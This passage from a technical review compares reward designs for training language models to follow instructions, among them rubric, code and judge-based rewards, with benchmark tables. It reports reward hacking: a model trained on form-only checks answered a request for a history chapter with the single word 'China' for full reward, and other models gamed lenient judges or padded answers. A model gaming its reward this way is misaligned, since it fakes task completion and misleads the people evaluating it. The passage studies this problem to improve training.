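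*IFDECORATOR* (2025) uses a stricter rule. An answer earns a reward only if it passes every program check, meets every criterion that a language model judges, and passes a separate "IntentCheck", in which a model works out what the user wanted and decides whether the answer provides it. A well-written answer that breaks a constraint therefore earns no reward, and neither does a list of keywords.

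### Putting content requirements into the reward

Goldstein and colleagues instead write the content into the constraints. LIFT-Train, the training set that accompanies their benchmark, includes requirements such as explaining how the ice hockey championships began, and a language model judges whether the text meets them. The team used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on LIFT-Train, and trained another copy on the constraint data from Pyatkin's team, which checks form alone:

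| | Form alone | Content included |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer length | 114 words at the start, 28.5 after 180 updates, 18 after 390 | Between 389 and 533.5 words throughout |
| Answers under 30 words that earned at least 80% of the full reward | 28.5% after 180 updates, 38% after 390 | 0% throughout |

The model trained on form alone was asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911–1912 revolution in which no word appears more than four times. It answered "China" and received the full reward. Given a counting problem that also required quotation marks nested three levels deep, it wrote a long run of ascending numbers in quotation marks.

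The two training sets also differ in their prompts, since LIFT-Train asks for whole documents, usually with an outline. To reduce this difference, the team trained on a version without outlines. The answers again stayed long, but the prompts still asked for documents. Adding content requirements to the prompts from Pyatkin's team would be a cleaner test.

The effects on benchmarks after 180 updates were less clear:

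| Test | Before training | Form alone | Content included |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are the fairest tests because neither training set was built around them. Goldstein and colleagues interpret the drops in the "form alone" column as a sign of reward hacking. However, if each prompt is scored as a pass or a fail, the standard error of a difference is almost two points on both tests, so chance could explain these changes. The fact that the answers became shorter is much stronger evidence of reward hacking.

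LIFT-Train's results in the table are also disappointing, with a gain of 40 points on its own benchmark but about one point or less on each of the others. Including content kept the answers from collapsing but taught little that carried over to other tests. Skills did carry over between kinds of task within LIFT-Bench. Training the larger Qwen3-32B only on tasks with outlines raised its score on whole-text tasks from 60.4 to 80.5, compared with 89.6 after training on both kinds.

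The reward is less strict than the team suggests when they write that a text with perfect form and no real content would get almost nothing. Their formula counts rules about language and keywords in the same 90% of the score as the content requirements, so on a prompt with equal numbers of each, such a text could get about half the reward.

### Code for hard constraints, a language model for soft ones

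VERIF, the method from Peng and colleagues, uses code to check hard constraints and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to check all the soft ones in a single pass. The answer scores 1 on each part if it meets every constraint of that kind and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

The team chose this division of labour after comparing how often different judges picked the better of two answers. Their dataset for testing reward models is called IFBench, but *it is not the benchmark of 58 unseen templates from Pyatkin's team*:

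| Judge | Correct when only hard constraints were broken | Correct when only soft constraints were broken | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

They then trained the SFT version of *Tülu 3* with different parts of the reward removed or replaced. The table gives all-constraints rates:

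| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.4% | 40.3% | 63% |
| VERIF | 84.5% | 54.0% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B judges hard and soft constraints | 81.7% | 51.2% | 70% |
| QwQ-32B judges soft constraints, hard ones ignored | 76.2% | 52.0% | 73% |
| Code checks hard constraints, soft ones ignored | 74.7% | 46.0% | 59% |
| VERIF with Qwen2.5-72B instead of QwQ-32B | 76.9% | 48.5% | 71% |

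Rewards from code checks alone produced the smallest gain, even on IFEval, where every constraint is hard. Most constraints in the training prompts were soft, and these rewards didn't cover them, so the result doesn't show that code checks are a poor way to teach hard constraints.

More surprisingly, QwQ-32B did nearly as well as VERIF when it judged everything, although it had picked the right answer in fewer than a third of the pairs with hard violations. Many of those failures were probably ties, which harm training less than rewarding the worse answer does.

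The training reward rose fastest when QwQ-32B was the only judge, and Peng and colleagues suspect that this judge was easier to fit or exploit. VERIF produced better final scores on all three tests, so a fast-rising reward is poor evidence of progress.

### A share of the criteria, or all of them

A rubric reward extends this approach to anything that someone can phrase as a yes-or-no criterion, including whether the answer does the task. Mehta and colleagues give this general form:

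r = (share of required criteria met) + α · (share of bonus criteria met) − β · (share of penalty criteria broken)

α and β set the weight of the extras. The team set both to zero when training on constraints, so an answer that met 28 of 30 criteria scored 0.93 and one that met 15 scored 0.5.

Chang and colleagues chose all-or-nothing scoring for Rufus-Air, their open training recipe from September 2026. Its instruction-following stage used two kinds of data, each with its own kind of check:

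- **Single messages.** About 14,000 prompts had two to six constraints each, all of which a program could check.
- **Conversations.** About 13,000 conversations averaged six turns and 2.7 criteria. Programs checked some criteria and a language model judged the rest. A model playing the user had tried to make the assistant fail, for example by revising earlier requirements.

The number of criteria helps explain the different choices. Before training, Mehta's model met 57.9% of criteria, and its prompts had a median of 19. If failures are independent, it would meet all 19 in about one of every 32,000 answers, so an all-or-nothing reward would teach it almost nothing. With three criteria, it would meet all of them 19% of the time. Chang and colleagues also removed prompts that a teacher model failed four times in a row and prompts that their own model already solved more than 80% of the time.

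All-or-nothing scoring is stricter than averaging on bad answers, but it is also more sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a sixth criterion required the useless leaflet "Lovely river. Warm river. Plan your visit today." to describe Lisbon, and the judge accepted its tone as warm, the leaflet would earn 0.83 under averaging and nothing under all-or-nothing scoring. But under all-or-nothing scoring, a judge that is right about each criterion 95% of the time would approve a perfect answer to a 19-criterion prompt only 38% of the time.

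For Rufus-Air, this stage brought large gains:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| AdvancedIF | 45.5 | 62.9 |
| MultiChallenge | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 67.9 | 71.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 87.6 | 86.4 |

Responses, including the reasoning, also shrank from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600. They seem to have kept their content, because the score on AdvancedIF, which also covers content, rose by 17 points.

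Chang and colleagues report no serious reward hacking in this stage, even though about half the prompts had checks on form alone. Checks on form therefore don't always lead to empty answers. The rewards for content in the conversations may have protected the model, and 90 updates may have been too few for the problem to develop. The team attributes the result to the model already being close to following instructions, which left little to exploit.

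The choice of criteria also mattered. When the team added optional criteria, bringing the total to about ten per prompt, the model wrote long, repetitive answers that tried to cover as many as possible. The team then went back to criteria that an answer must meet. They did not compare all-or-nothing scoring with averaging, so the gains don't show which is better. Zhang and colleagues did compare them in their experiments on relabelled failures, and averaging led by at most 2.8 points.

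### What a fallible judge does to the result

The quality of the judge matters more in reinforcement learning than in DPO. Wen and colleagues, who built the IF-CRITIC judge, trained two models with both methods and three different judges. These are their scores on the first turn of Multi-IF:

| Judge | Qwen2.5 7B, DPO | Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
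| None (starting model) | 76.1 | 76.1 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 77.9 | 75.3 | 76.7 | 75.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4 | 78.6 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| IF-CRITIC | 81.3 | 81.9 | 80.8 | 83.8 |

Replacing the Skywork model with IF-CRITIC as the judge added 3 to 4 points under DPO and 7 to 8 under GRPO. With Skywork, GRPO left the Qwen model slightly worse than before training. A likely reason is that DPO used the judge only once, to pick the best and worst of ten answers, whereas GRPO kept sampling new answers and could drift towards those the judge overrated. On SysBench, which tests system prompts, however, GRPO beat DPO with all three judges.

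Judges tend to miss violations. Goldstein and colleagues compared their judge with human graders on 305 answers. It wrongly rejected 6 of the 227 answers that met the requirement and wrongly accepted 45 of the 78 that did not. When given the whole document instead of the relevant section, it accepted 68 of the 78. Training does little to correct violations that the judge misses, and part of the 40-point gain on LIFT-Bench may come from texts that the judge accepted even though they did not meet the requirement.

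One remedy is to train the judge, as Peng and colleagues did with a 7-billion-parameter model and about 130,000 of QwQ-32B's evaluations. Tülu 3 reached 80.0% on IFEval with this judge. It reached 77.1% with the same small model before that training, and 84.5% with QwQ-32B as the judge. The small judge needed one GPU instead of eight.

Another remedy is to change how GRPO uses a noisy score. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies small differences, so a small grading error can count as much as a real success. When Chang and colleagues removed this division in a later training stage on web search, the model scored higher at every matched evaluation. They did not test the change on constraints.

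### What preferences still add

Even a good rubric covers only what its writers thought to include. Rufus-Air's training therefore ends with RLHF, using a Skywork reward model with a length penalty. Chang and colleagues had found that answers grew longer during earlier training without becoming more useful, and no earlier stage had explicitly checked for harmful or incoherent content. After RLHF, the win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a chat test, rose from 38.6% to 53.0% for creative writing and from 83.1% to 89.1% for hard prompts. The vendor's own version of the base model still scored higher on creative writing, at 60.3%.

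This stage did not weaken constraint following, as the IFBench score went from 80.0% to 80.7% in the team's own evaluation. The team had left constraint prompts out of this stage because the reward model could not score them reliably. Pyatkin and colleagues, by contrast, applied both preferences and checks to the same prompts and lost most of their IFBench gain. Keeping the two on separate prompts may therefore work better, but the experiments differ too much in model and scale to settle the question.

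Using separate prompts can still make instruction following worse. In trial runs, this happened with one alternative prompt set and with an unfiltered version of the set the team finally used.

Yoon and colleagues do not use a reward model. Their bonus for plausible answers comes from a frozen copy of the starting model. If that model has already been through preference learning, the bonus relies on that earlier training rather than replacing it.
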